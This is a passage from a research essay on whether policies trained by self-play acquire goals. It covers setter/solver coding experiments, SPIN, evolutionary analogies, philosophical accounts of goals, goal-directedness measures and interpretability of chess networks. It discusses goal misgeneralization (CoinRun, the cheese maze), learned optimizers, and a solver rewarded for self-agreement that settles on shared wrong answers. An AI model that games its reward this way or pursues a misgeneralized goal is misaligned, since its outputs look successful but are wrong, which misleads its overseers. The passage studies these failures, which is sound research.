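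They rewarded the solver either for correct answers or for agreement, meaning the share of its 16 answers to a problem that matched the one being scored. They rewarded the setter for low solve rates, checking answers against either the program's true output or the output that the setter claimed. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always produce a single whole number. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language. Afterwards it was:

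| Filter | Setter's answer key | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | Correctness | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Setter's claim | Correctness | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

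Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. This is clearly true for Python, where every loop without the filter collapsed. Even a solver rewarded for correctness couldn't learn from programs whose output changed from run to run. The small language has no such programs, and only the solvers rewarded for agreement fell well below their starting accuracy in that language.

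The agreement reward also shows why a solver's accuracy is poor evidence of its goal. A Python solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself became almost as accurate as one rewarded for being right when the filter was on. Without the filter, its answers agreed almost perfectly and were nearly all wrong. On clean tasks, answers that agreed had also tended to be correct, much as the coin in CoinRun had been at the right-hand end of the level during training.

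Without the filter, the Python solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when its setter used true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that clean, well-structured tasks make it easier for the solver to settle on shared wrong answers. But the effect may not be general, because in the small language the solver ended up more accurate when its setter used true outputs (0.38) than when the setter used its own claims (0.18).

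Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the rejected programs through. When they let 5% through, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training more than doubled, from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test problems hardly changed. At 20%, test accuracy was still 0.651, but at 40% it was 0.004. This collapse did not show in an average that included other kinds of coding problem, which was still slightly above its starting value at 40%. The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, letting 5% through only after 150 steps reduced later accuracy from 0.686 to 0.481, although doing so from the start had hardly reduced it.

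Even with the strict filter, learning stalled late in training, when fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals entered the pool. The filter also wouldn't stop a setter from relying on ever longer chains of small problems, because programs built that way run correctly and give the same output each time.

### Learning to prefer reference answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, a method that starts from prompts paired with reference answers, such as answers written by people. In each round, the current model $\pi_k$ writes its own answer $y'$ to every prompt. Training then adjusts a new model $\pi$ to increase

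$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_k(y')},$$

where $y$ is the reference answer and $\lambda$ is a constant. A logistic loss gives less weight to pairs for which this gap is already large. The new model then writes the answers for the next round.

The reference answers stay fixed while the answers the model must beat change every round. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and A makes up half of the reference answers, but the model gives A 80% of the time. If training reaches the exact optimum in each round with $\lambda = 2$, the model's share of A falls to 67%, then 59%, then 54%, approaching the references' 50%.

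Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that such methods amount to imitation. They describe training as a game between the model and a scorer, which is optimized to give reference answers higher scores than the model's answers, much like the discriminator in a GAN. In the simplest version, every score lies between $-R$ and $R$. In the example, the best scorer gives A a score of $-R$ and B a score of $R$. The reference answers then have an average score of 0 and the model's answers an average of $-0.6R$, a gap of $0.6R$. This gap is proportional to the total variation distance between the two distributions, so it reaches zero only when the distributions match. For the logistic version that SPIN uses, Li and colleagues derive the KL divergence instead.

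SPIN therefore has a fixed objective, though this doesn't guarantee steady progress towards it. In the two-answer example with $\lambda = 0.4$, the model's share of A would fall from 80% to 11% and then rise to 96%. Li and colleagues' convergence theorem applies to the average of all the models, in the simplest version of the game, when scores are bounded and the model can represent the reference distribution. In practice, people use the last model, and SPIN's scores are unbounded.

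The benchmark results fit the imitation account. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Averaging their figures gives 63.2% for the original model, 64.9% after ordinary training on the reference answers, and 64.8% after three rounds of SPIN. A variant they designed to keep the scores bounded reached 66.7%. These benchmarks measure what the model can do and don't show that it has a goal of beating its earlier self.

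A model can do well at SPIN's contest without becoming likely to write the reference answer. Suppose an update raises that answer's probability from 0.1% to 0.4% and the probability of the model's earlier answer from 10% to 20%. The reference answer wins the comparison because its probability grew by a larger factor, but the model is still 50 times as likely to repeat its earlier answer. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that over successive rounds, reference answers became less probable than the model's own answers even though they earned higher rewards.

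## Can an agent have a goal if its training maximized nothing?

A policy that acts without a search like KataGo's can get a goal only from its training. In a cyclic game, self-play may not improve any single quantity, so one might conclude that such a policy can't have a goal. Biologists and philosophers have debated a similar inference about living things, which natural selection also shapes through competition with one another.

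### The argument from selection

A biologist may describe a cactus as trying to survive and its spines as a strategy for keeping herbivores away. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha calls this "agential thinking". It treats an evolved organism as if it were an agent with a goal, such as survival and reproduction, and its traits as strategies for achieving it. One possible justification is that selection favours traits that raise fitness (roughly, the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave), so organisms should end up acting as if they were trying to maximize fitness.

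This justification weakens when a trait's fitness depends on how many others have the trait, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. A trait that pays only when it is rare loses its advantage as it spreads. Under such selection, Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, writes that average fitness typically isn't maximized, and that it is implausible that anything closely related to fitness is. This suggests an argument:

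1. We may treat a product of selection as having a goal only because selection made it act as if it were maximizing something.
2. When fitness depends on what others do, selection may maximize nothing.
3. In those cases we have no justification for treating the product as having a goal.

The argument would also apply to self-play, where a policy's payoff depends on the other policies.

Okasha's work supports the second step, but he doesn't draw the conclusion. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, and concludes that biologists have to show empirically that organisms are well adapted. He also distinguishes treating an organism as an agent, which he thinks is often justified, from treating selection itself as an agent that picks the best organisms, which he thinks often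 causes confusion. The argument above uses the failure of the second idea to reject the first.

The biologist Alan Grafen is more optimistic. In his "individual as maximizing agent" analogy, an organism chooses among possible traits to maximize some measure of fitness. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, he argues that a precise link between this choice problem and the equations for gene frequencies would justify treating organisms as optimizers. Some population geneticists hold that selection maximizes nothing. In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, Grafen attributes their view to a misunderstanding of what fitness maximization means, though he allows that researchers may find substantial exceptions.

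Grafen's early proofs didn't cover frequency dependence. *Adaptation, fitness and the selection-optimality links* (2014) points out a different problem. Grafen's links between selection and optimality hold even when genetic constraints are strong, so they can't show that selection will produce well-adapted behaviour.

### Hawks and doves

The main reply to the argument is that an individual can do as well as possible given what the others do, even if no measure of the population's success rises. In the Hawk–Dove game, for example, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A hawk fights for it and a dove backs down from a fight, so a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. Two doves share it equally. When two hawks fight, one gets the prize and the other suffers an injury worth −4, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

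If a share $p$ of the population are hawks, a hawk earns $-p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 3p$ on average, and a dove earns $1 - p$:

| Share of hawks | Hawk earns | Dove earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Almost all | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Hawks spread when they are rare and decline when they are common, so the population settles at half hawks. If it starts with almost no hawks, selection cuts the average payoff from 1 to 0.5.

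Selection does still raise the product of the two shares, $p(1-p)$, which increases from either side to its maximum at one half. But this product measures how evenly mixed the population is, and nobody would call that the goal of a hawk or a dove. The average payoff is no better as a test for self-play, because in a zero-sum game it is always 0, even if the game is transitive and self-play steadily raises a rating.

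When half the population are hawks, neither a hawk nor a dove could gain by switching. Okasha (2022) argues in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* that adaptation should mean this when fitness depends on others. The rest of the population is part of each individual's environment, and a well-adapted individual plays a best response to it.

This preserves the idea that the individual is doing as well as it can, but the goal we attribute to it no longer singles out an action. When half the population plays hawk, hawk and dove have the same expected payoff, so an animal that wants the highest payoff could play either one or toss a coin. With 25% hawks it should play hawk, and with 75% it should play dove. An animal that always plays hawk is also playing a best response at 50%, but it would still play hawk at 75%. So we can't tell from an animal's behavior at equilibrium whether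 it is pursuing a high payoff. The same applies to a policy whose opponent plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability.

The biologist Andy Gardner defends agential thinking because it produces testable predictions. His paper *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019) distinguishes a trait's having an optimum from its being at that optimum. To say what the optimum is, we have to specify an agent and a goal, but we don't have to assume that evolution has reached it. In Hawk–Dove, the equilibrium share of hawks is the prize divided by the cost of injury, so doubling the cost from 4 to 8 should reduce the share from a half to a quarter. This is a useful prediction about a population, but to attribute a goal to one trained policy, we need the kind of prediction that would cover what a particular hawk will do.

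### When the population never settles

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that rare alternatives can't displace once everyone plays it. In Hawk–Dove, playing hawk half the time is such a strategy. Newcomers that always play hawk do as well against the existing population as its own members do, but they earn −1 against each other, while a member of the population earns −0.5 against them. Newcomers that always play dove earn 1 against each other, while a member earns 1.5 against them, so selection removes both kinds of newcomer.

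In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time isn't stable in this sense. A newcomer that always plays rock does exactly as well as everyone else, even against other rock players, so selection doesn't remove it. If rock players become common by chance, paper players can spread.

Okasha gives the real example of side-blotched lizards. In parts of California, the males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males defend large territories and outcompete the less aggressive blue males. Blue males outcompete yellow males, which look like females and mate on other males' territories. Yellow males outcompete orange ones. The share of each colour rises and falls in turn.

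Okasha argues that these strategies have no biological function, because at any time most of the lizards are using a strategy that selection is acting against. (This needn't be true in every cycle. If 60% of players choose paper, 35% rock and 5% scissors, paper is the best response and most players are already using it.) A learner that cycles in the disc game is in a similar position to the lizards, so his conclusion may seem to support the argument that the learner has no goal.

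But a function isn't the same as a goal, and Okasha (2022) discusses a case where they differ in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which one could test with artificial lights. But selection preserved the behaviour for an advantage that usually goes with light levels, probably avoiding predators. Similarly, training in CoinRun reinforced running right because it led to the coin, but getting the coin wasn't the agent's goal. An orange lizard, too, could have the goal of keeping rivals out of its territory even while orange males are becoming rarer.

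### Three accounts of a goal

Whether a policy has a goal depends partly on what we think a goal is. Three accounts of goals lead to different conclusions about a policy that wins for a reason absent from its training.

Suppose two prey policies train against predators that are also learning, and that all chase by predicting where the prey will go next. One prey learns to zigzag constantly. The other learns to watch how the predator responds and adjust its movements. Both then meet a predator whose wheels skid on sharp turns. No predator skidded during training, but both prey turn sharply and escape.

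They also meet a predator that can see only moving objects. The zigzagging prey keeps zigzagging, and the predator catches it. The watchful prey happens to pause, notices that the predator has lost track of it, and stays still.

In Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander's selected-effects theories, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that caused selection to keep it. Training kept the prey's zigzag because it disrupted predators' predictions, so that is its function. Making a predator skid is a side effect, just as an insect's mating display can also attract predators. If we use functions to identify goals, the prey's goal is to beat opponents like those it met in training, because only its wins against them shaped it.

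This answer is less definite than it looks. The zigzag spoiled a prediction, which led to an escape, which earned a reward. Okasha notes that choosing one effect in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. We could equally say that training kept the zigzag because it led to escapes, without mentioning the kind of predator.

The watchful prey may never have escaped by standing still during training, which raises the question of whether standing still can have a function. Okasha describes a similar problem with *Daphnia*, a small crustacean whose young grow protective teeth on their necks when they detect chemicals from predators. An individual may grow these teeth even if none of its direct ancestors did. He argues that the teeth still have a function because the ability to grow them helped other members of the ancestral population. By the same reasoning, standing still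 has a function if training preserved a general ability to find movements that work. The theory applies less clearly when training adjusts a single network, because it was designed for selection among inherited variants.

It also matters whether we mean the function of the agent or of the system it belongs to. Gardner thinks a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium may count as an agent in its own right or as part of the body's response to infection, and that both views are valid when they give the same predictions. The two views give different predictions for the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, whose role was to expose weaknesses but who were rewarded for winning. An exploiter that valued its role might stop short of winning once it had revealed a weakness, but nothing in its training rewarded stopping there.

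Daniel Dennett says we take the "intentional stance" when we treat something as having beliefs and desires, and that we should do so when it helps us understand and predict what that thing does. He denies that there is a sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. On his account, a policy's training history matters only as a clue to which goals, if any, best predict its behaviour.

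Assuming that the zigzagging prey is trying to escape correctly predicts its behavior against the predator that skids, but not against the predator that sees only movement. Assuming that it always zigzags correctly predicts its behavior against both. For the watchful prey, the goal of escaping predicts its behavior against both predators, while no fixed movement does. The definition of a goal used so far is close to this account.

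A goal can seem to predict an agent's behavior well because nobody has tried the right test. *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, as if they had planned a route. Experiments that Okasha cites show that the spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Where that rule leads to the prey, following it is easy to mistake for planning.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed stricter tests for animals. To count as goal-directed, an action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome and whether the action still causes it. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after experimenters have made the food unattractive is acting from habit. Okasha thinks the second requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what. For the watchful prey,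 the equivalent of devaluing the food would be to reward prey for getting caught, under a new rule that the policy can read. If the prey kept escaping as skilfully as before, its goal would be escape rather than winning.

On a third kind of account, a system has a goal if it represents an outcome internally and uses that representation to choose what to do. For example, it could compare its present state with the represented outcome and act to reduce the difference. Okasha suggests that this kind of account is the best hope for treating goal-directedness as a real feature of the world.

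*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) applies a demanding notion of having a goal to machine learning. It discusses trained networks that themselves search through possible outputs or plans and score them by an objective the network represents, which may differ from the training objective. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that in reinforcement learning, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but the finished network doesn't necessarily represent reward or try to get it. If that's right, we couldn't infer the policy's goal from the training objective, even if that objective never changed.

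The watchful prey might predict where each movement would lead and choose one that ends in escape, or it might repeat whatever movement last increased its distance from the predator. Both mechanisms could beat the two new predators, but only the first involves a representation of escape. We could distinguish them by putting the only exit behind the predator, so that the prey has to move closer to the predator to escape.

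The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected to an older account of this kind. He argued that we usually can't see the internal program, so we must judge goals by behaviour. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we find out that it is. The reply is sound, but it doesn't help us tell whether a network has a goal when nobody understands its inner workings.

### A single purpose

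Okasha treats an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits contribute to one overall goal. He describes ants infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. An infected ant forages as usual by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. A biologist who tried to explain all of the ant's behavior by its own survival and reproduction would misunderstand it.

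A policy could lack this unity, and be a mix of heuristics instead, even if every reward it received was for winning. For example, it might learn to rush one kind of opponent early in training and to retreat from another kind later, because each response helped it win at the time. A new opponent that resembles both kinds might trigger both responses alternately, so that the policy advances and retreats without achieving anything.

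Wilson objects that people can be agents despite a great deal of inner conflict, so unity of purpose must be a matter of degree. The same is presumably true of policies. A policy that acts indecisively against one unusual opponent may still pursue winning against all the others.

### The same training with and without a goal

Two rock-paper-scissors programs show why we can't infer whether an agent has a goal from whether its training maximized something. The first stores a move and plays it. The second stores a guess about the opponent's next move, reads the rules, and plays whatever beats that guess. Training changes the stored move in the first program and the stored guess in the second.

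Both programs can learn to play paper every time against the frozen opponent that plays rock 60% of the time, which maximizes a fixed quantity. If the opponent instead keeps switching to beat them, both can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever without improving on any measure of skill from one cycle to the next. Under either kind of training, the two programs may make exactly the same moves as each other.

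If we reverse the rules so that the losing move wins, the first program plays the same move as before, while the second switches to the move that beats its guess of the opponent's move under the new rules. The second program therefore has the goal of winning and the first doesn't, however we trained them. The second still has that goal when it guesses wrong and loses.

The second program has this goal only because its designer put it there, as Wu did with KataGo. The example therefore shows only that a program can have such a goal even if its training maximized nothing. Whether training would produce one in an ordinary network is a separate, empirical question.

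Training against changing opponents could help produce a goal. No single move keeps winning against them, so a policy that works out what wins has an advantage it wouldn't have against a fixed opponent. Moving the coin during training had a similar effect in CoinRun. But if opponents change slowly, a learner can get by with one stored move at a time, replacing it through updates as they change.

Meeting varied opponents close together makes it harder for a policy to rely on a single stored move. If it faces equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players and can tell them apart before it moves, any single move averages 0, while choosing the right reply to each player scores 1 per round. A policy could achieve that score either by working out the winning reply from the rules or by memorizing three replies.

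## Can a goal be found in a policy's behaviour or inside its network?

To tell whether a policy pursues a goal or has only memorized its replies, some researchers measure how well a supposed goal predicts the policy's behaviour, and others examine its network.

### How well a goal predicts a policy

If we should attribute goals where they help with prediction, as Dennett holds, then we can try to measure how much they help. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a single decision, a policy that pursues $U$ should choose action $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

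$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}.$$

The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At $\beta = 0$ the prediction is random choice, and as $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. Among all policies that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random, so the prediction assumes nothing about the policy except how well it does. MEG uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the real policy best, and compares that prediction with a blind guess among the $n$ available actions:

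$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right. The mouse scores $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), if it always goes to the cheese, and 0.19 nats if it does so 80% of the time.

In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, rock earns 0, paper earns 1 and scissors earns −1. The predicted probability of paper is $e^\beta/(1 + e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$, which is 67% at $\beta = 1$, 87% at $\beta = 2$, and approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows. A policy that always plays paper scores the logarithm of three times that probability. This score approaches $\log 3$, or about 1.10, which is the policy's MEG for the utility "win" and the highest possible MEG for one choice among three actions.

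A policy that plays each move a third of the time scores 0 against every opponent. Any $\beta$ other than 0 predicts some moves too often and others too rarely, and the average logarithm is highest when all three predictions are equal. The measure therefore can't distinguish the unbeatable equilibrium policy from a policy with no goal.

The score of the always-paper policy depends entirely on who it plays:

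| Opponent | Average payoff of always-paper | MEG for "win" |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | 1.10 |
| 60% rock, 20% paper, 20% scissors | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| 34% rock, 33% paper, 33% scissors | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0 | 0 |
| Always scissors | −1 | 1.10 |

Against the uniform opponent, all moves earn the same, so the supposed goal doesn't help predict which move the policy makes. The score jumps from 0 to 1.10 as soon as paper has any advantage, because MEG ignores the scale of the utilities and $\beta$ can be as large as needed. The last row comes from letting $\beta$ be negative, which gives the worst possible policy the same score as the best possible one. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest reversing the sign of the score for policies that do worse than chance.

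During self-play the opponent keeps changing, so a frozen policy's MEG could go from 1.10 to 0 and back. A score against one opponent therefore does little to identify a goal. The score is more useful if the test includes several opponents and the policy can tell them apart. Suppose rock, paper and scissors players are equally common, and the policy sees which one it faces before it moves. A policy that always chooses the winning reply still scores 1.10, but one that always plays paper now scores 0, because the same $\beta$ has to fit a win against rock, a draw against paper and a loss against scissors. No other way of valuing wins, draws and losses raises that score above 0, so MEG here is consistent with the requirement that one goal should account for a policy's behaviour across opponents.

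The same method distinguishes the two programs from the previous section, one of which stores a move and the other a guess about its opponent. Against a rock player under the ordinary rules, both play paper and score 1.10. If half the rounds use reversed rules that the programs can read, the program that stores a move scores 0, while the one that stores a guess still scores 1.10.

MEG also depends on which outcomes the utility function can describe. If it can refer to the moves themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For example, a policy that always plays paper perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards playing paper. If the utility function can't refer to what a policy is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness.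 They add that MEG measures behaviour only under the tested conditions, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations.

The researchers tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a target while avoiding a cliff. Scores fell when the agent acted at random more often. Enlarging the target also lowered scores, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the target. For the same reason, beating weak opponents is weak evidence that a policy pursues winning.

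### Resembling an optimizer, and using one's abilities

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure how goal-directed a policy is without identifying its goal. They generate one set of policies by choosing actions at random and another by optimizing randomly drawn reward functions, some of which are sparse (only a few events earn a reward). They then train a classifier to tell which set a policy came from. If the sets are equally large and the classifier gives a policy a probability $p$ of being an optimized one, the policy's goal-directedness score is $p/(1-p)$. For example, a probability of 80% gives a score of 4.

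Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each. The best clue to whether a policy had been optimized was whether it stayed in the same state. Optimized policies did so less often and tended to visit states with more exits. Tests in a larger environment, a simulated taxi, were inconclusive. In one, they changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops and wasn't optimal for anything, yet the classifiers rated it about as goal-directed as before.

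They also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one random token per text. A classifier given the models' activations learned to separate the two kinds, and still ranked them correctly when the models had been trained on a different set of problems. So sparse feedback leaves a trace in the network. But we already know that a self-play agent's feedback was sparse, because it got one result per game. Detecting that trace wouldn't show whether the agent has the stored move or the stored guess, since the same training could have produced either.

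An agent can also fail at a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing an agent's results with the best it could do given its capabilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose an agent has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the agent's measuring skill would give 17 cm. If the agent averages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because it gains 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choices. An agent that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

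Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it on the parts of a task separately. In one task, models could measure up to five blocks as often as they liked, with an error of about 10% each time, before building the tallest two-block tower. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. Of the eight models tested in March and April 2025, all now superseded, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is a fairly stable trait.

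The method assumes that the model can fit the parts together, and that small tasks take less motivation than large ones. It also tests only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing something else that its training rewarded, such as finishing quickly.

A score that allows for ability would help with game-playing agents that lose in strange ways. KataGo's network misjudges rings of stones even when no opponent is attacking them, so its defeats needn't lower such a score. The score is harder to apply to the uniform rock-paper-scissors player. Against an opponent that always plays rock, this player scores 0 if it could have noticed the pattern. If it couldn't, the best result it is capable of is the same as the random result, so its score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

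### Working backwards from equilibrium play

We could also observe two trained policies playing each other and try to work out what each values. This problem, called inverse game theory, is hard when players mix several actions at a Nash equilibrium. Those actions must all earn the same on average, or the player would gain by dropping the worst one. The player's own preferences therefore give it no reason to choose one of these actions over another.

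In rock-paper-scissors, a change in one player's preferences can alter the opponent's equilibrium behaviour while leaving the player's own unchanged. Suppose player 1 gets 2 rather than 1 for winning with rock, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. At the new equilibrium, player 1 still chooses each move a third of the time. Player 2 now plays rock 1/3 of the time, paper 5/12 and scissors 1/4, which makes player 1's three moves equally good. Someone who watched only player 1 could not tell that it values winning with rock more than winning with the other moves.

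Many different payoff tables also share the same equilibrium. Uniform play by both sides fits ordinary rock-paper-scissors and the reversed game, in which the usual loser wins. It also fits a game in which one player tries to match the other's move while the other tries to avoid a match, and a game in which every payoff is zero. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) proposed a way to predict behaviour in such settings in *Computational Rationalization*, and they explain in an extended version (2013) that the all-zero reward makes any behaviour appear rational. Excluding it may leave no reward that fits, because real players make mistakes.

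Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, accept that many payoff tables fit the same behaviour and ask how many rounds we must observe to estimate the whole set. For exact equilibria, no number is enough in general. Suppose the opponent always makes the same move. If our player always chooses action 2, we can conclude that action 2 earns at least as much as action 1. But if the player chooses action 1 once in a billion rounds, the two actions must earn exactly the same. A finite record may not show which case we are in. Estimation becomes possible if every action in use has a known minimum probability, or if the players are only approximately at equilibrium.

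Mistakes can help us infer a player's payoffs. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always, as $\pi_\beta$ does. A player that chooses rock twice as often as paper therefore values rock $\log 2/\beta$ more than paper. According to *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a zero-sum game with $m$ actions for one player and $n$ for the other gives $m + n - 2$ equations of this kind. A game with three moves each therefore gives four equations for nine payoffs. These can have a unique solution only if we already know enough about the game's structure to describe it with at most four unknown numbers, and if the equations are different enough from one another.

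This also requires knowing $\beta$. Otherwise, a careful player with low stakes looks the same as a careless player with high stakes (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025). The method in their paper, *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, can recover both the payoffs and the carelessness by fixing the overall scale of the payoffs in advance, but only if play isn't uniform. The worst case is rock-paper-scissors, whose players choose uniformly however careless they are and however much they care about winning, so the equations reduce to 0 = 0.

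*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) shows that observing enough sufficiently different equilibria can narrow the possible payoffs of the actions in use to a single set. Waugh and colleagues predict behaviour directly, so they don't need a unique set of payoffs. They choose the most random prediction that would leave the players with no more regret than their observed behaviour does, under every utility function in a stated family.

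Games between two converged self-play agents are thus among the least informative places to look for the agents' goals. Putting an agent against opponents that make mistakes gives it a reason to prefer some actions over others. Even then, finding a payoff table that would justify the agent's choices doesn't show that the agent contains one. We could easily find a table that fits the program that stores a move, but that program has no such table in it.

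### What AlphaZero's network represents

Looking inside the network might settle questions that its behaviour leaves open. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues studied the chess version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned only by playing itself. They calculated the values of many human chess concepts, such as which side has more material, for positions from human games. They then tested whether a simple formula could predict these values from the network's activations at different layers and stages of training.

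Many human concepts were predictable in this way, although AlphaZero trained without human games. The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* reports that the study used about 100,000 human games, and that the network first learned piece values, then acquired basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of training steps. In the later *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), researchers extracted concepts that go beyond ordinary human knowledge and taught them to four grandmasters, who got better at solving positions that illustrated them.

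These results show that self-play can produce general knowledge about a game, not just memorized positions. They are weaker evidence about goals. A formula that reads material from the activations shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it to choose moves. The network would be expected to represent who is winning, because it was trained to predict the result of each game. It could do this without trying to win, just as a chess commentator can tell who is winning without favouring either side.

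### Looking ahead without a search program

Like AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search program. Whether the network itself looks ahead, which was left open for KataGo, is easier to study in Leela. Its network is a transformer that handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles words, so researchers can examine what it computes about a particular square. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the version in these experiments as having 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It takes one position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move.

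Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used activation patching. They ran the network on a position and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less the network favoured the original best move. If a square plays no part in the decision, copying its activations should make little difference.

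The squares that pieces would move to later in the best line of play were unusually important. Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between squares, that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. They then trained a simple probe on the activations to predict the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. It was right 92% of the time in positions where the network rated a single line as best.

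The interventions provide stronger evidence than the AlphaZero study because they show that the network uses information about future moves when it chooses the current one. But the positions were unusually complex, so we can't infer from the result how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also didn't work out the exact algorithm, and they tested only a single line of play, whereas search requires comparing several.

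The 2025 follow-up reports some evidence that the network considers alternative lines, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, another 2025 study of a chess network, has the subtitle "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". If a network finds a winning line but plays another move because of a general preference for safer-looking moves, it contains both a planner and a heuristic that overrides it. Whether such a network pursues winning would then depend on how often this happens and how much it reduces the network's chances of winning.

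Even a network that always followed its look-ahead might not choose moves because they lead to a win. Leela's network learned to suggest the moves that a search program ranked highest, and the designers gave that program its objective. The network may have learned to predict the moves that usually follow from a given position, and to suggest first moves that begin familiar winning sequences. Or it may predict where several lines end, evaluate those endings and choose the line with the best one, which, unlike the first process, would involve a represented goal.

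To tell these apart, researchers would have to change how the network evaluates an ending without changing its predictions of the moves. If they made checkmate register as a loss and the network then avoided lines leading to it in many kinds of positions, its choices would depend on the represented result, but not if it kept playing towards checkmate. The patching experiments targeted the future moves, not the value of the result. Researchers also can't tell the network that checkmate now loses, because its input doesn't include the rules.

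### An adversary that chooses the situations

Such tests look for a goal after training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether the choice of training situations affects which goal an agent learns. In one test, a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the same corner in nearly all the training mazes. The agent can do well in training by pursuing either the cheese or the corner, an ambiguity similar to the one in CoinRun.

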